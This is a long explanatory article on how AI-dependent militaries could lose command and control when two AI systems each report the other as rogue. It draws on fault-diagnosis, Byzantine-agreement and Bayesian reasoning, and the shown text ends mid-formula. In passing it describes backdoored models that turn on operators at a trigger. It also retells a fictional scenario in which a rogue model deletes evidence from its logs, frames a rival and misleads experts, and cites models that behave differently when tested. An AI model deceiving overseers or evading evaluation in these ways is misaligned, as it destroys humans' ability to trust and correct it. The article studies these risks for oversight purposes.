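# Loss of Command and Control in AI-Dependent Military Systems: When Conflicting AI Assessments Cannot Be Resolved

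## What is command and control, and how can an AI-dependent force lose it?

Command and control, usually shortened to C2, is the authority, people, procedures and communications through which a commander directs forces and learns what they are doing. The US military's definition, which appears in *Command and Control*, a glossary entry from the American standards agency NIST, begins with "the exercise of authority and direction by a properly designated commander". The words "properly designated" matter because someone with the right radio and codes can move troops, but does not command them unless a higher authority conferred the command.

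Soldiers have known for centuries that a force can lose C2 when a messenger dies or the enemy forges an order. Contradictory reports are also an old problem, and artificial intelligence gives it a new form. Armed forces now use software to interpret information, recommend action and pass on instructions. Two such systems can contradict each other while nobody at headquarters can tell which to believe. In the extreme case, each system reports that the other is rogue. A rogue system no longer acts as its legitimate commanders intend, whether because of a fault, an intrusion or goals of its own. A system that is not rogue is called sound, though it can still make mistakes.

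### One order down, one report up

Suppose a theatre commander decides to disable the air defences along a stretch of coast. Staff officers list the targets, including a radar on a headland, and assign an aircraft and a weapon to each. They publish these assignments in an air tasking order, which sets out what each unit will fly, where and when. A squadron plans its part, the crew takes off, and an authorised officer clears the attack.

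Information then has to travel the other way. The crew reports what it saw, a drone photographs the headland, analysts judge whether the radar still works, and the commander either moves on or sends another aircraft. According to U.S. Air Force doctrine in *The Tasking Cycle*, this work has six stages, which in practice repeat and sometimes run in parallel. A headquarters therefore has many orders and reports in transit at any moment.

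AI can be used at several points on this route. Image-recognition software finds the radar in satellite pictures, and other software matches it with intercepted signals. Another program ranks the radar against forty other targets and proposes an aircraft and a munition. Software can also break an order such as "silence the coastal defences" into requests for imagery, tanker aircraft and jamming. After the strike, it can draft the damage assessment that goes back up the chain of command. If one platform supplies both the picture used to justify the strike and the picture used to judge it, a single fault can lead to a bad order and keep the mistake from showing up in the report.

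### Recommending, acting and approving

A decision-support system is software that analyses information and recommends action but leaves the formal decision to a person. Rosen and Anderson-Samways give an example in *AI Decision Support Systems*. Analysts ask for targets in an area. The software combines intercepted enemy communications, satellite images of concealed vehicles and social media posts from nearby civilians, and returns a ranked list of targets, with a confidence level, sources and an estimate of civilian damage for each. An analyst picks one and asks for strike options. When new intelligence indicates that the target is about to move, the analyst asks for new options that use only forces already in place. The revised plan uses a munition with a larger blast radius, and the commander and a military lawyer have to weigh that against letting the target escape.

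A person authorises everything in this example, but such systems "structure the decision space before the human enters it", as Rosen and Anderson-Samways put it. An officer can cross an item off a list more easily than notice that one is missing. Items that should not be on the list can also get through. In 2026, flawed intelligence prepared with AI nearly led US forces to board a Chinese ship, according to CNN reporting in The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

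An AI agent carries out a task over many steps, using tools and issuing its own instructions, rather than answering a single request. It may query a database, redirect a sensor and hand part of the job to another agent before any person sees a result. An agent can still serve as decision support if its last step is a recommendation. The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, classes its Agent Network project as decision support. According to its *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options within seconds, but do not select or strike targets on their own.

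How much control a person has over an AI system depends on that person's place in the decision loop. *Code, Command, and Conflict* (Mishra, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) uses the common distinction between people inside, on and outside the loop. Inside the loop, nothing happens until a person approves it. On the loop, the machine proceeds unless a person steps in, and one person may be watching many machines. Outside the loop, nobody is in a position to step in. When systems conflict and the person responsible cannot decide what to do, the action stops if it needs that person's approval but continues if the person is only supervising.

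The stakes are highest in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the systems that warn of attack and carry nuclear orders. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025) distinguishes nuclear command and control, which is the president's exercise of authority over nuclear operations, from NC3, which is the facilities, equipment, communications, procedures and people that make it possible. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems. In September 2025 Shanahan, a retired general who once led the Pentagon's Project Maven, saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into NC3. But he considered its arrival in neighbouring systems all but certain, and worried that leaders might not know that AI had shaped the information they received. A leader could then face conflicting AI assessments without realising that they came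 from AI.

### How dependent were armed forces by late 2026?

The clearest confirmed use is the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir built for the US military. It merges separate data streams into one picture for commanders and speeds up targeting. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) describes it as the Pentagon's flagship AI platform for command and control. A senior Pentagon research official told a conference that Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). At the same conference, the department's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, credited Maven with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during the campaign against Iran. That is roughly one target every four minutes. In October the Marine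 Corps made the system available to all its commands, according to *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026).

These figures come from officials promoting the system, and "helping" could mean anything from finding a target to tracking it. A head count also measures use better than dependence. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reports stronger evidence of dependence, the AI chief's remark that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" systems that the military once used to analyse data. Staff might have checked any of those systems when the main picture seemed wrong. Several screens that draw on one platform can all go wrong together, which engineers call a common-cause failure. It is also unclear who is responsible for the platform, since Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm to Vincent in November 2026 who was directing the Maven programme.

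The policy behind this growth is the AI Acceleration Strategy, a memo of 9 January 2026 in which Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Department of War (2026) to become an "AI-first" force. The memo established seven projects, including Agent Network, which covers work "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to attacking it. Hegseth also told the department to get the latest commercial models to its forces within 30 days of their public release. He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is the match between what a system pursues and what its operators want, so Hegseth was accepting some risk of rogue behaviour.

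Replacing models quickly also creates a problem, because officers who have learned how one model behaves must then learn how another does. Rosen and Anderson-Samways noted reports that Maven incorporated Anthropic's model Claude. By September 2026, the Pentagon was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

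A memo is evidence of intent, and a good part of the American programme was still intent in December 2026:

- Agent Network launched in June, with testing to continue through its development and fielding. Tucker (2026), in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, reported continuing concerns about the power and governance of such agents.
- Army Cyber Command was already expanding its use of agents in network operations. It had also "mapped out" an entire cyber protection team composed of agents, according to Lawrence (2026), in *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations*. That team is a design, not a confirmed unit.
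- Autonomous Warfare Command, a proposed headquarters for the military's scattered drone efforts, has a deadline of 1 October 2027 for its initial capability. The date comes from a memo obtained by Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

Other armed forces have moved in the same direction. Mishra and colleagues describe the wartime use of two Israeli targeting systems, Lavender and Gospel, and of Palantir software, which Ukraine used to combine commercial satellite images with classified intelligence for long-range strikes during the liberation of Kherson. China has said it aims to adopt AI across its military ("intelligentization") as part of a plan to modernise its forces by 2035.

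### Three ways to lose control

Writers on AI often warn of "loss of control" without defining control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and names four requirements. Whoever is in control must be able to set and change goals. There must be a working loop of sensing, decision-making and intervention, in which each round of sensing picks up the effects of the last intervention. The system needs enough power and a wide enough range of responses to cope with what happens around it, which the cyberneticist Ross Ashby called requisite variety. Finally, the people and subsystems involved must pursue compatible goals.

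Each part of the loop can fail. Sensing fails through distortion, delay or dead sensors, and decision-making fails through paralysis, rigidity or corrupted processing. Intervention fails when actions come at the wrong time, in the wrong place or not at all. Chin and colleagues add that control always belongs to a particular actor at a particular level, so a battery commander may have full control of the guns while the general has lost control of the battery. They also point out that disruption alone can cause people to lose control, without any AI gaining it.

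The definition is rather broad for military purposes. By this definition, an army that loses to a stronger enemy has lost control because it lacked the capacity to achieve its goals, even if every order arrived and every unit obeyed. C2 in the ordinary sense can survive a defeat. It is lost when the loop between commander and force breaks, which can happen in at least three ways.

1. The link is cut. Jamming, a severed cable or the destruction of a headquarters stops orders going down or reports coming up. Commanders usually know that this has happened, because they hear nothing.
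2. The force obeys the wrong source. An enemy may forge an order, or tamper with a model so that it behaves normally in testing and turns against its operators when a trigger appears. Agents add to the exposure. An Army official quoted by Lawrence (2026), in *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs*, warned that if adversaries attack the service's own agents, "now we're exposed". Here the links work and the reports may look normal, so the commander may be the last to find out.
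3. Commanders cannot tell which source is right. Messages arrive, units stand ready to obey, and headquarters can see that something is wrong because two sources contradict each other. It has no way to say where the fault lies.

Restoring communications does not help a force in this last position, because its communications never failed. Disconnecting one of the sources may help, but only if commanders disconnect the rogue one. If they disconnect the reliable one instead, the force will follow the rogue source on its own commanders' orders.

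### Three kinds of conflict

Contradictions between military AI systems also differ in what they are about. The examples here are invented.

In a conflict of assessments, two systems describe the same situation differently. For example, when both monitor the same stretch of sea at dusk, one might classify a group of small boats as an attack forming up and the other as a fishing fleet heading home. Neither system has to be rogue, since a sound system can misread a radar return. The disagreement is about the boats, so a patrol aircraft could in principle settle it by flying over them.

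In a conflict of orders, the force receives two instructions that it cannot carry out together. For example, a drone squadron gets an order through its usual battle-management software to hold position, and another through a backup channel to destroy a bridge. Both orders pass authentication, which checks that a message came from the claimed sender and that nobody altered it. Observing the bridge would not resolve the conflict, because the squadron needs to know who has the authority and what that person decided last. The orders may conflict simply because one of them arrived late.

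In mutual accusation, two systems each report that the other is rogue. For example, a cyber-defence agent reports that an intruder has taken over the battle-management system and requests that headquarters disconnect it. The battle-management system reports that the cyber-defence agent is rogue, citing the agent's attempt to disconnect a healthy system in the middle of a battle. Each report, if true, is a reason to distrust the other. An officer would normally check the logs, but they may have passed through one of the two systems.

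No armed force has publicly reported a dispute of this kind, but some of the technology that could contribute to one is in development. The Army's Project Griffin, which Lawrence describes, aims to build agents that read the service's network sensors and automatically take defensive action against intruders. Such agents need some way to classify other software as hostile, and they can make mistakes.

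One kind of conflict can also lead to another. If a system treats persistent disagreement about the boats as a sign of tampering, a disagreement over what is on the water becomes a claim that the other system has been compromised. If both systems can also issue instructions, the units below them may soon receive two orders, each to ignore the system that sent the other.

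## If two AI systems each call the other rogue, what can be inferred?

The closest published description of two AI systems calling each other rogue is a work of fiction, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. It explores how a close race between several AI companies might unfold in 2027. The two systems are company research models, not military ones.

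Researchers at OpenBrain, the leading company, find signs that their model Agent-4 is deceptive and seeks power. Their memo leaks, and the US president orders a test in which Agent-4 and Elara-3, a model from the rival company Elaris Labs, evaluate each other. Elara-3 is under much less suspicion, but nobody can rule out that it is misaligned too.

The Department of Energy isolates copies of both models from their other running instances, to prevent collusion, and gives the copies both models' complete memory banks and output logs. Over a week, the models devise and run hundreds of tests. They decode each other's memories, set each other real tasks and search each other's internal activity for signs of deception. Elara-3 becomes increasingly confident that Agent-4 is rogue, which the reader knows is true. But Agent-4 has already removed the most damaging evidence from its logs, and it draws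 attention to whatever looks most suspicious in Elara-3's record. The human scientists find the results ambiguous.

The White House decides that it cannot let a model that is "more likely than not to be misaligned" keep running, so it orders OpenBrain to shut down Agent-4. It lets Elara-3 continue under strict controls while testing goes on. The public sees only a redacted report. Chinese experts study the results with the help of Deep-1, a Chinese model that is itself rogue and steers them towards doubt. Most of them remain uncertain, but they lean towards the view that Agent-4 is the better aligned of the two and that Washington shut it down for refusing to serve American dominance. This view appeals to Chinese leaders who already believed that the United States wanted dominance, and it starts to spread to other countries.

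In a commentary on the scenario, AI Futures Project argues that a sound system has an advantage in such a contest, because "reality has no holes in it, but false stories do". That claim is about the long run. In the scenario, a week of testing by the world's most capable machines was too short to expose the holes, and a headquarters in the middle of a battle would have much less time. A fictional scenario also can't establish how often the truth would win, but part of the question can be answered by working out what two accusations logically imply.

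### What the four possible results rule out

Computer engineers met a version of this problem in the 1960s, when machines were becoming too complex for people to check by hand. *On the Connection Assignment Problem of Diagnosable Systems* (Preparata, Metze and Chien, 1966; journal version 1967) described a computer whose units test one another. The US Army, Navy and Air Force helped pay for the work.

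In their model, a sound unit always reports correctly on the unit it tests, while a faulty unit may report anything, whatever the other unit's state. The verdict "B is faulty" can therefore be relied on only if the unit that issued it is sound, which is usually what the engineers are trying to find out.

The model applies regardless of why a unit is faulty. This suits a dispute about rogue systems because, as the Washington think tank CNAS (2026) points out, an AI system that an adversary has compromised may behave much like one that learned the wrong goals in training. For the same reason, commanders who correctly identified the rogue system would still not know whether an enemy was behind it.

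When two systems test each other, there are four possible results:

| A's report on B | B's report on A | States that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | Sound | Neither is rogue, or both are |
| Sound | Rogue | Only A is rogue, or both are |
| Rogue | Sound | Only B is rogue, or both are |
| Rogue | Rogue | Only A is rogue, only B is rogue, or both are |

If B accuses A while A clears B, the rules imply that A is rogue. If A were sound, its report would be correct, so B would be sound as well. But then B's accusation would also be correct and A would be rogue, which is a contradiction. B could still be either sound or rogue. Queen's University's *Lab # 4* (2009), a programming exercise about faulty computer chips, has a similar table, which concludes only that at least one of the two chips is faulty for this case.

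If two systems each call the other rogue, the model rules out only the case in which both are sound, because two sound systems would have cleared each other. Either one system is rogue or both are, and the accusations don't show which. If only one is rogue, its accusation is false and the other's is true. If both are rogue, both accusations happen to be true, although nobody should trust either system. Mutual accusation is the least informative of the four possible results because it leaves three possible states, while each of the others leaves two.

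Asking the two systems again may not help. In the exercise from Queen's University, a faulty chip gives the same answer every time it is paired with the same chip. A rogue system that is lying also has good reason to repeat its answer.

### Why two systems are too few

Preparata and colleagues also showed that when at most *t* units are faulty, engineers can be sure of identifying all the faulty ones from one round of tests only if there are at least 2*t* + 1 units in total.

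An example with *t* = 2 and four units, A, B, C and D, shows why 2*t* units are too few. A and B each report that the other is sound and that C and D are faulty, while C and D report the reverse. Either pair could produce these results by being faulty and consistently giving false reports, so the results cannot show which pair is faulty.

Two systems that accuse each other are the smallest case of this stalemate. Here *t* is 1, so the minimum is three systems. Even a commander who knew that exactly one of the two was rogue could not tell which.

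Adding one more unit breaks the tie if all the units test one another. When at most *t* of the 2*t* + 1 units are faulty, at least *t* + 1 are sound, and these will all clear one another. In any ring of *t* + 1 units where each clears the next, if one unit is sound, its report is correct, so the next is also sound, and so on around the ring. The units in the ring are therefore either all sound or all faulty, and they can't all be faulty because at most *t* units are. The engineers can then believe what the units in the ring report about the other units.

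Besides having enough units, the system needs at least *t* others testing each one, since a unit whose testers are all faulty has had no reliable test. Preparata and colleagues illustrate the problem with five units in a ring, each testing only the next. Suppose B accuses C, C accuses D, and all the other reports are favourable. If there are at most two faults, C must be faulty, but D may or may not be. To find out about D, the engineers would have to replace C and run the tests again. That is a reasonable way to repair a computer, but it is harder to do with a battle-management system during an attack.

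This argument depends on *t*, the maximum number of rogue systems, which the engineers have to assume because the test results don't reveal it. For three military systems, the argument holds only if at most one is rogue. If two of them share a base model or a data feed, a common-cause failure could make both rogue at once, and they would then outvote the sound one.

### Removing a pair without finding the culprit

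Das, Thulasiraman and Agarwal (1994), in *Diagnosis of t/(t+1)-Diagnosable Systems*, studied how to narrow the faults down to a group of at most *t* + 1 units when tests don't single out the faulty one. With one fault, that means at most two suspects. A commander whose two AI systems accuse each other already has only two suspects, so this method wouldn't narrow the search.

In secure multi-party computation, a field of cryptography, several parties calculate a result together although some of them may cheat. *Efficient Secure Multi-party Computation* (Hirt, Maurer and Przydatek, 2000) proposed a rule called player elimination. When something goes wrong and the parties can't agree on who cheated, they find a pair that contains at least one cheater and expel both, even though one may be honest. The rule works because fewer than a third of the parties are cheaters. With ten parties and three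 cheaters, expelling three pairs removes every cheater and at most three honest parties, which leaves at least four honest ones.

A force with ten independent systems might accept that price. A force with two would have none left.

Beerliová-Trubíniová and Hirt (2006), in *Efficient Multi-party Computation with Dispute Control*, record each dispute on a public list and stop the two parties from dealing with each other privately, while letting both continue to work with everyone else. A single dispute shows only that at least one of the two is corrupt. But an honest party gets into disputes only with corrupt ones, and there are at most *t* of those, so any party in dispute with more than *t* others must be corrupt. With *t* = 1, a system in dispute with two others must be rogue. If there are only two systems, neither can be in dispute with two others, so this rule cannot identify which one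 is rogue.

### The Byzantine generals

In the diagnosis model, somebody reads all the test results in one place. A dispersed force may have nobody who can do this, and a rogue system could then tell different units different things.

In 1980 *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, by Pease, Shostak and Lamport, showed that a set of three computers cannot tolerate one faulty member if that member can send inconsistent information to the other two. Engineers had assumed that three computers were enough. In 1997 a former Boeing employee told Lamport that the people who built the company's passenger aircraft had designed for the problem after coming across the work in 1986, but that the people working on its military aircraft in the late 1980s and early 1990s did not understand it.

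Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982) retold the problem as a story in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*. Divisions of a Byzantine army surround a city, and their generals can communicate only by messenger. One general commands and the others are lieutenants, but any of them, including the commander, may be a traitor. The army needs a procedure that ensures that all loyal lieutenants obey the same order and that, if the commander is loyal, they obey the order the commander sent.

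With three generals and one traitor, no procedure can do this. Suppose Lieutenant 1 receives the order "attack", and Lieutenant 2 reports having received "retreat". Either Lieutenant 2 is a traitor lying about a loyal commander, or the commander is a traitor who sent two different orders. Lieutenant 1 sees the same messages in both cases. Since the commander may be loyal, Lieutenant 1 has to attack. By the same reasoning, a loyal Lieutenant 2 who was told to retreat has to retreat. So if the commander is the traitor, one loyal division attacks while the other withdraws.

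Lamport and colleagues proved that coping with *t* traitors requires at least 3*t* + 1 generals, so more than two-thirds must be loyal. Their proof relies on the fact that three generals cannot cope with one traitor among them. If six generals could cope with two traitors, three could cope with one by each playing the parts of two generals. The same limit applies even if the divisions only have to attack within ten minutes of one another.

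In a group of four generals, the loyal ones can still agree if one is a traitor. The commander sends an order to three lieutenants, and each lieutenant passes the order he received to the other two. Each then follows the majority of the three versions he has, or retreats if there is no majority. If a lieutenant is the traitor, his version is outvoted. If the commander is the traitor, the three loyal lieutenants compare the same three messages and so reach the same decision.

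The bound is higher than the diagnosis model's 2*t* + 1 because the generals have no neutral party to read all the messages. A headquarters that receives both accusations directly is much like the engineers reading test results. Scattered batteries and squadrons are more like the lieutenants, because a rogue system could tell one battery that headquarters has disowned the other system and tell the next battery that nothing is wrong.

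### What signatures change

The problem is easier to solve if the generals can sign their messages in a way that nobody can forge. The lieutenants then show each other the signed orders they received. If the commander signed both "attack" and "retreat", they know that the commander is a traitor, and they choose the same action because they apply the same rule to the same pair of orders. The loyal generals can now agree even if one of the three is a traitor. With the signed-message procedure of Lamport and colleagues, the loyal lieutenants choose the same action however many traitors there are.

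Pease and colleagues had given 2*t* + 1 as a sufficient number of computers when messages carry signatures. That is also the smallest number that guarantees most of the computers are sound, which a force would need to settle conflicting reports by majority vote among its systems.

The signatures in the 1980 work only had to withstand random faults, and Lamport has called them a metaphor. Protecting against an intruder or a deceptive AI would require real cryptography. Even perfect signatures would do little to resolve mutual accusations. They expose a sender who issues two contradictory orders, but when A signs "B is rogue" and B signs "A is rogue", neither has contradicted itself. The signatures confirm only that each accusation came from the system that signed it.

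### Agreement is not truth

The generals' problem is about getting loyal parties to act alike, so a force whose systems agree may still not know what is happening.

"The Byzantine Generals Problem" applies its procedure to ballistic missile defence, among other uses. Several processing sites compute the same result from radar data and take a majority vote. A faulty radar may send different readings to different sites. The procedure makes all the working sites use the same reading, but it doesn't correct a reading that is wrong. For important inputs, the paper recommends several separate radars, and the sites then still need a procedure for using all that data consistently.

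Suppose a rogue system tells every air-defence battery that a friendly aircraft is hostile. With enough sound computers and a good procedure, the batteries can all end up with the same report. They may then all fire at the aircraft, whereas some might have hesitated without the procedure.

The bound of 3*t* + 1 also has little bearing on a dispute between two systems. Lamport and colleagues note that the problem is trivial with only two generals, because a single lieutenant obeys the commander and has no other lieutenant to disagree with. When two systems each report that the other is rogue, the hard question for a headquarters is which report is correct.

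### How the accusations change the odds

A weakness of the diagnosis model for military purposes is that its sound units never make mistakes. *The Chip Problem* relaxes the model a little by giving a bad chip a fixed probability of reporting wrongly, but its good chips are still always right. Real systems can raise false alarms even when they are sound, so two systems that call each other rogue may both be sound. The question then becomes how likely each combination of sound and rogue systems is.

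Analysts can use Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, to work out what the two accusations imply if they have the necessary rates. The numbers in this example are invented, and no armed force has published real ones.

- Before the dispute, A has a 5% chance of being rogue and B has a 2% chance, independently of each other.
- A sound system accuses a rogue one 90% of the time, and accuses a sound one 1% of the time.
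- A rogue system accuses a sound one 80% of the time, and accuses another rogue one 50% of the time.

If only A is rogue, the chance of mutual accusation is 80% × 90%, or 72%, because A must make a false accusation and B must make a true one. If both are sound, each must separately raise a false alarm, and the chance of that is 1% × 1%, or one in ten thousand. The last column shows each of these chances multiplied by the starting chance of its state, with the results scaled to add up to 100%.

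| State | Chance beforehand | Chance of mutual accusation in that state | Chance after mutual accusation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only A is rogue | 4.9% | 72% | about 72% |
| Only B is rogue | 1.9% | 72% | about 28% |
| Both are rogue | 0.1% | 25% | about 0.5% |
| Neither is rogue | 93.1% | 0.01% | about 0.2% |

The mutual accusations are very strong evidence that at least one system is unsound. They reduce the chance that both are sound from 93% to almost zero. A one-sided accusation would be much weaker evidence. If B accused A while A cleared B, there would still be about a 47% chance that both were sound, because a single false alarm would be enough to produce that result.

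The near-certainty that at least one system is rogue depends heavily on the false-alarm rate. If two sound systems each wrongly flag the other 10% of the time instead of 1%, the chance that neither is rogue rises from 0.2% to about 16%. Commanders who dismantled both systems would then have roughly a one-in-six chance of dismantling two sound ones.

A false-alarm rate of 1% can also give the same 16% if the false alarms are not independent. A bad software update might make each system look like an intruder to the other, so that they always raise the alarm together. Or a sound system might treat an accusation against itself as a sign that the accuser is rogue. If it answers a false accusation with one of its own half the time, the chance of mutual accusation between two sound systems rises from one in ten thousand to about one in a hundred. Designers could easily build in this response by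 accident, since an attempt to disconnect a healthy system looks like an attack.

The result also depends on the assumption that A and B go rogue independently. If half the cases in which B is rogue came from a cause that also affects A, and each system's overall risk stayed the same, the chance that both are rogue when each accuses the other would rise from 0.5% to about 6.5%.

#### Which system is it?

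The accusations provide no evidence about which system is rogue, so the lean towards A comes entirely from earlier suspicion. Before the accusations, it was about 2.6 times as likely that only A was rogue as that only B was (4.9% against 1.9%). Afterwards the ratio is still about 2.6 (72% against 28%).

Under the White House's standard in the scenario, a commander would disconnect whichever system was more likely than not to be rogue. That commander would disconnect A, which would leave a rogue B in charge about 28% of the time. A second observer who began with the suspicions reversed, 2% for A and 5% for B, would conclude from the same two reports that B was 72% likely to be rogue. Mutual accusation cannot resolve such a disagreement. The foreign governments in the scenario are a fictional example, since they distrusted Washington before they read its report.

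The odds stay put because the example gives both systems the same rates. In general, they change according to this formula:

odds after = odds before × [F(A) × D(B)] ÷ [F(B) × D(A)]

"Odds" here means the chance of "only A" divided by the chance of "only B". F(A) is how often a rogue A would accuse a sound B, and D(A) is how often a sound A would accuse a rogue B. F(B) and D(B) are defined the same way, with A and B swapped.

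Suppose A is a battle-management system that is poor at spotting intruders. It would catch a rogue B only 45% of the time, while B would still catch a rogue A 90% of the time. A sound A is now less likely to accuse a rogue B, so the mutual accusation is stronger evidence that A is rogue. The chance that only A is rogue rises from 72% to about 83%.

Differences in how rogue systems behave can reverse which system is more likely to be rogue. Suppose a rogue A would usually avoid attention and accuse a sound B only 20% of the time, while a rogue B would still accuse a sound A 80% of the time. The probability that only B is rogue is then about 60%, against 39% for only A, even though A was the more suspect system at the start.

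The formula does not include the rate at which two sound systems accuse each other. A low false-alarm rate, which a manufacturer might advertise, helps to establish that at least one system is rogue, but not which one. Knowing which system accused first doesn't help either, unless there is some reason to think that rogue systems are quicker or slower to accuse than sound ones. A rogue system might accuse first to discredit the other, or it might wait and retaliate.

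So to learn anything from the accusations themselves, a commander needs good estimates of F and D. Engineers can estimate D by planting a known rogue system and counting how often the sound one reports it, although a real rogue may be better hidden. F is harder to estimate, because it describes how often a system would lie after going rogue in a way nobody has yet seen. Tests may also mislead. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, describes models that recognise when they are being evaluated and change their behaviour, and it has built more realistic test environments in response. If A were rogue and recognised the test, it might accuse nobody during it. Its commanders would then record a low F(A), and when A accused B in wartime, the formula would lead them to suspect B.

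## Can a third system, a vote or an inspection settle the dispute?

A commander whose two AI systems report each other as rogue can consult a third. In the invented example, those reports left a 72% chance that only system A was rogue and a 28% chance that only B was. Suppose system C reports that B is rogue and A is not. If C reports at the same rates as the other two and has a 2% chance of being rogue, regardless of whether A or B is, the chance that only B is rogue rises from 28% to about 97%.

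C's report is much weaker evidence if C and A can go wrong together. Suppose they share a base model, so that C is rogue in half the cases where A is rogue and in 2% of the cases where A is not. The chance that B alone is rogue then rises to only about 63%. If a rogue C would also always support A, that chance is about 41%, and A is still more likely than B to be rogue even though two of the three systems report that B is.

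### The arithmetic of a majority vote

The same problem affects ordinary mistakes by sound systems. Suppose three systems judge whether a group of boats is hostile, and the headquarters acts on the answer that at least two of them give. Each system is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others. The majority is wrong in two situations:

- Exactly two systems are wrong: 3 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 2.7%.
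- All three are wrong: 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1%.

The vote therefore fails 2.8% of the time, compared with 10% for a single system.

Now suppose that half of each system's 10% error rate comes from errors that all three share, perhaps because they all read the same jammed satellite feed. All three are then wrong together in 5% of cases. In the other 95%, each is wrong independently at a rate of 5 ÷ 95, or 5.26%, which keeps its overall error rate at 10%. The chance that at least two are wrong in those cases is 3 × 0.0526² × 0.9474 + 0.0526³, or about 0.8%. Across all cases, the chance that at least two are wrong is 5% + (95% × 0.8%), or about 5.8%.

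Adding voters does little to prevent errors that the systems share. A majority of nine systems would be wrong about 0.09% of the time if their errors were independent, but still 5% of the time if they shared half their errors.

### Twenty-seven programs for launching an interceptor

In the 1980s, engineers hoped to avoid shared errors by having separate teams write the same program. In the best-known test of this idea, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986), students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a missile-defence program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked from one specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each version had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment, in which Knight and Leveson ran all 27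 on a million more.

Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed on the same test 1,255 times. Given their individual failure rates, this would have happened about 126 times if the failures had been independent. On two of the tests, eight programs failed.

Some of the shared mistakes came from gaps in the students' mathematics. Four programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong results in borderline cases when a computer rounds its numbers. More than one program overlooked one of the ways three points can lie on a straight line. Programs from both universities shared faults, and the version by the most experienced real-time programmer had several in common with others. Knight and Leveson suspected that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so people working separately make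 the same mistakes on them. They cautioned that they had tested only one small application, and that voting might still work, though less well than it would if programs failed independently.

### When two frozen sensors outvote a working one

The Airbus A320 carries three sensors that measure its angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. If the angle grows too large, the wing stalls. On 27 November 2008, an A320 operating as XL Airways Germany Flight 888T took off from Perpignan, France, for a check of its systems before it went back to Air New Zealand at the end of a lease.

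Three days earlier, workers had rinsed the aircraft without properly shielding the sensors, according to the Flight Safety Foundation, whose account draws on the French investigators' final report. Water got into at least two of the sensors and froze at cruising altitude, leaving them stuck at 4.2 and 3.7 degrees, which were normal angles for cruising. Later in the flight, the crew slowed down to confirm that the automatic protections would prevent a stall. The protections never activated because the two frozen sensors had, in effect, outvoted the working one.

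The third sensor set off a stall warning, but the crew lost control and the recordings ended 62 seconds later. The BEA's *Synopsis, History of Flight and Organisation of the Investigation* records that all seven people aboard died. The pilots' lack of specific training for check flights also contributed to the crash, as did starting the test at about 4,000 feet, when Airbus's manual set a minimum of about 10,000.

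Investigators documented the computer's vote more explicitly after a 2014 incident in which nobody was hurt. Two sensors on a Lufthansa A321 froze as it climbed out of Bilbao, and the protections pushed the nose down although there was no danger of a stall. The aircraft lost 4,000 feet. The aviation safety entry *A321, en-route, near Pamplona Spain, 2014* explains that a flight-control computer had rejected the data from the third sensor, the only one still working, because it differed from the other two.

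The crew could stay level only by pulling back constantly on the control stick, so they messaged the airline's maintenance staff. A fault message on board pointed to the third sensor, and the technicians first suggested switching off the unit that handled its data, but that didn't help. They then looked at the individual readings and realised that the other two sensors might be frozen. They told the crew this 41 minutes after the crew first made contact, according to Aviation Safety Network's *Serious incident Airbus A321-231 D-AIDP, Wednesday 5 November 2014*. The crew switched off a unit fed by one of the frozen sensors, which restored normal handling, and they landed safely in Munich.

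The vote had made the working sensor look faulty, and the first investigators believed that it was. Access to the separate readings from before the computer combined them helped the investigators. A disagreement between two military AI systems would be harder to sort out than one among three vanes on a fuselage, because an analyst may have no simple physical quantity to compare.

### Do different AI models make the same mistakes?

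In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. They combined 23 language models with five agent systems and three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the entry tests. Across a million further tests, two or more programs failed on the same test 429 times, compared with about 115 times expected if they had failed independently. They traced most of the errors to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, a cause Knight and Leveson had not given for the students' errors.

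Voting still helped a lot. A single program failed 387 times on average, but a majority vote among three failed 131 times. Of the 17,296 possible groups of three, 11,844 never failed.

Results are less encouraging when language models answer questions directly. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. In one set of 71, when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies, so a force that buys the three best models may get three whose errors are unusually alike.

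Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how many independent opinions a panel really contains, using this formula:

effective votes = *n* ÷ [1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*]

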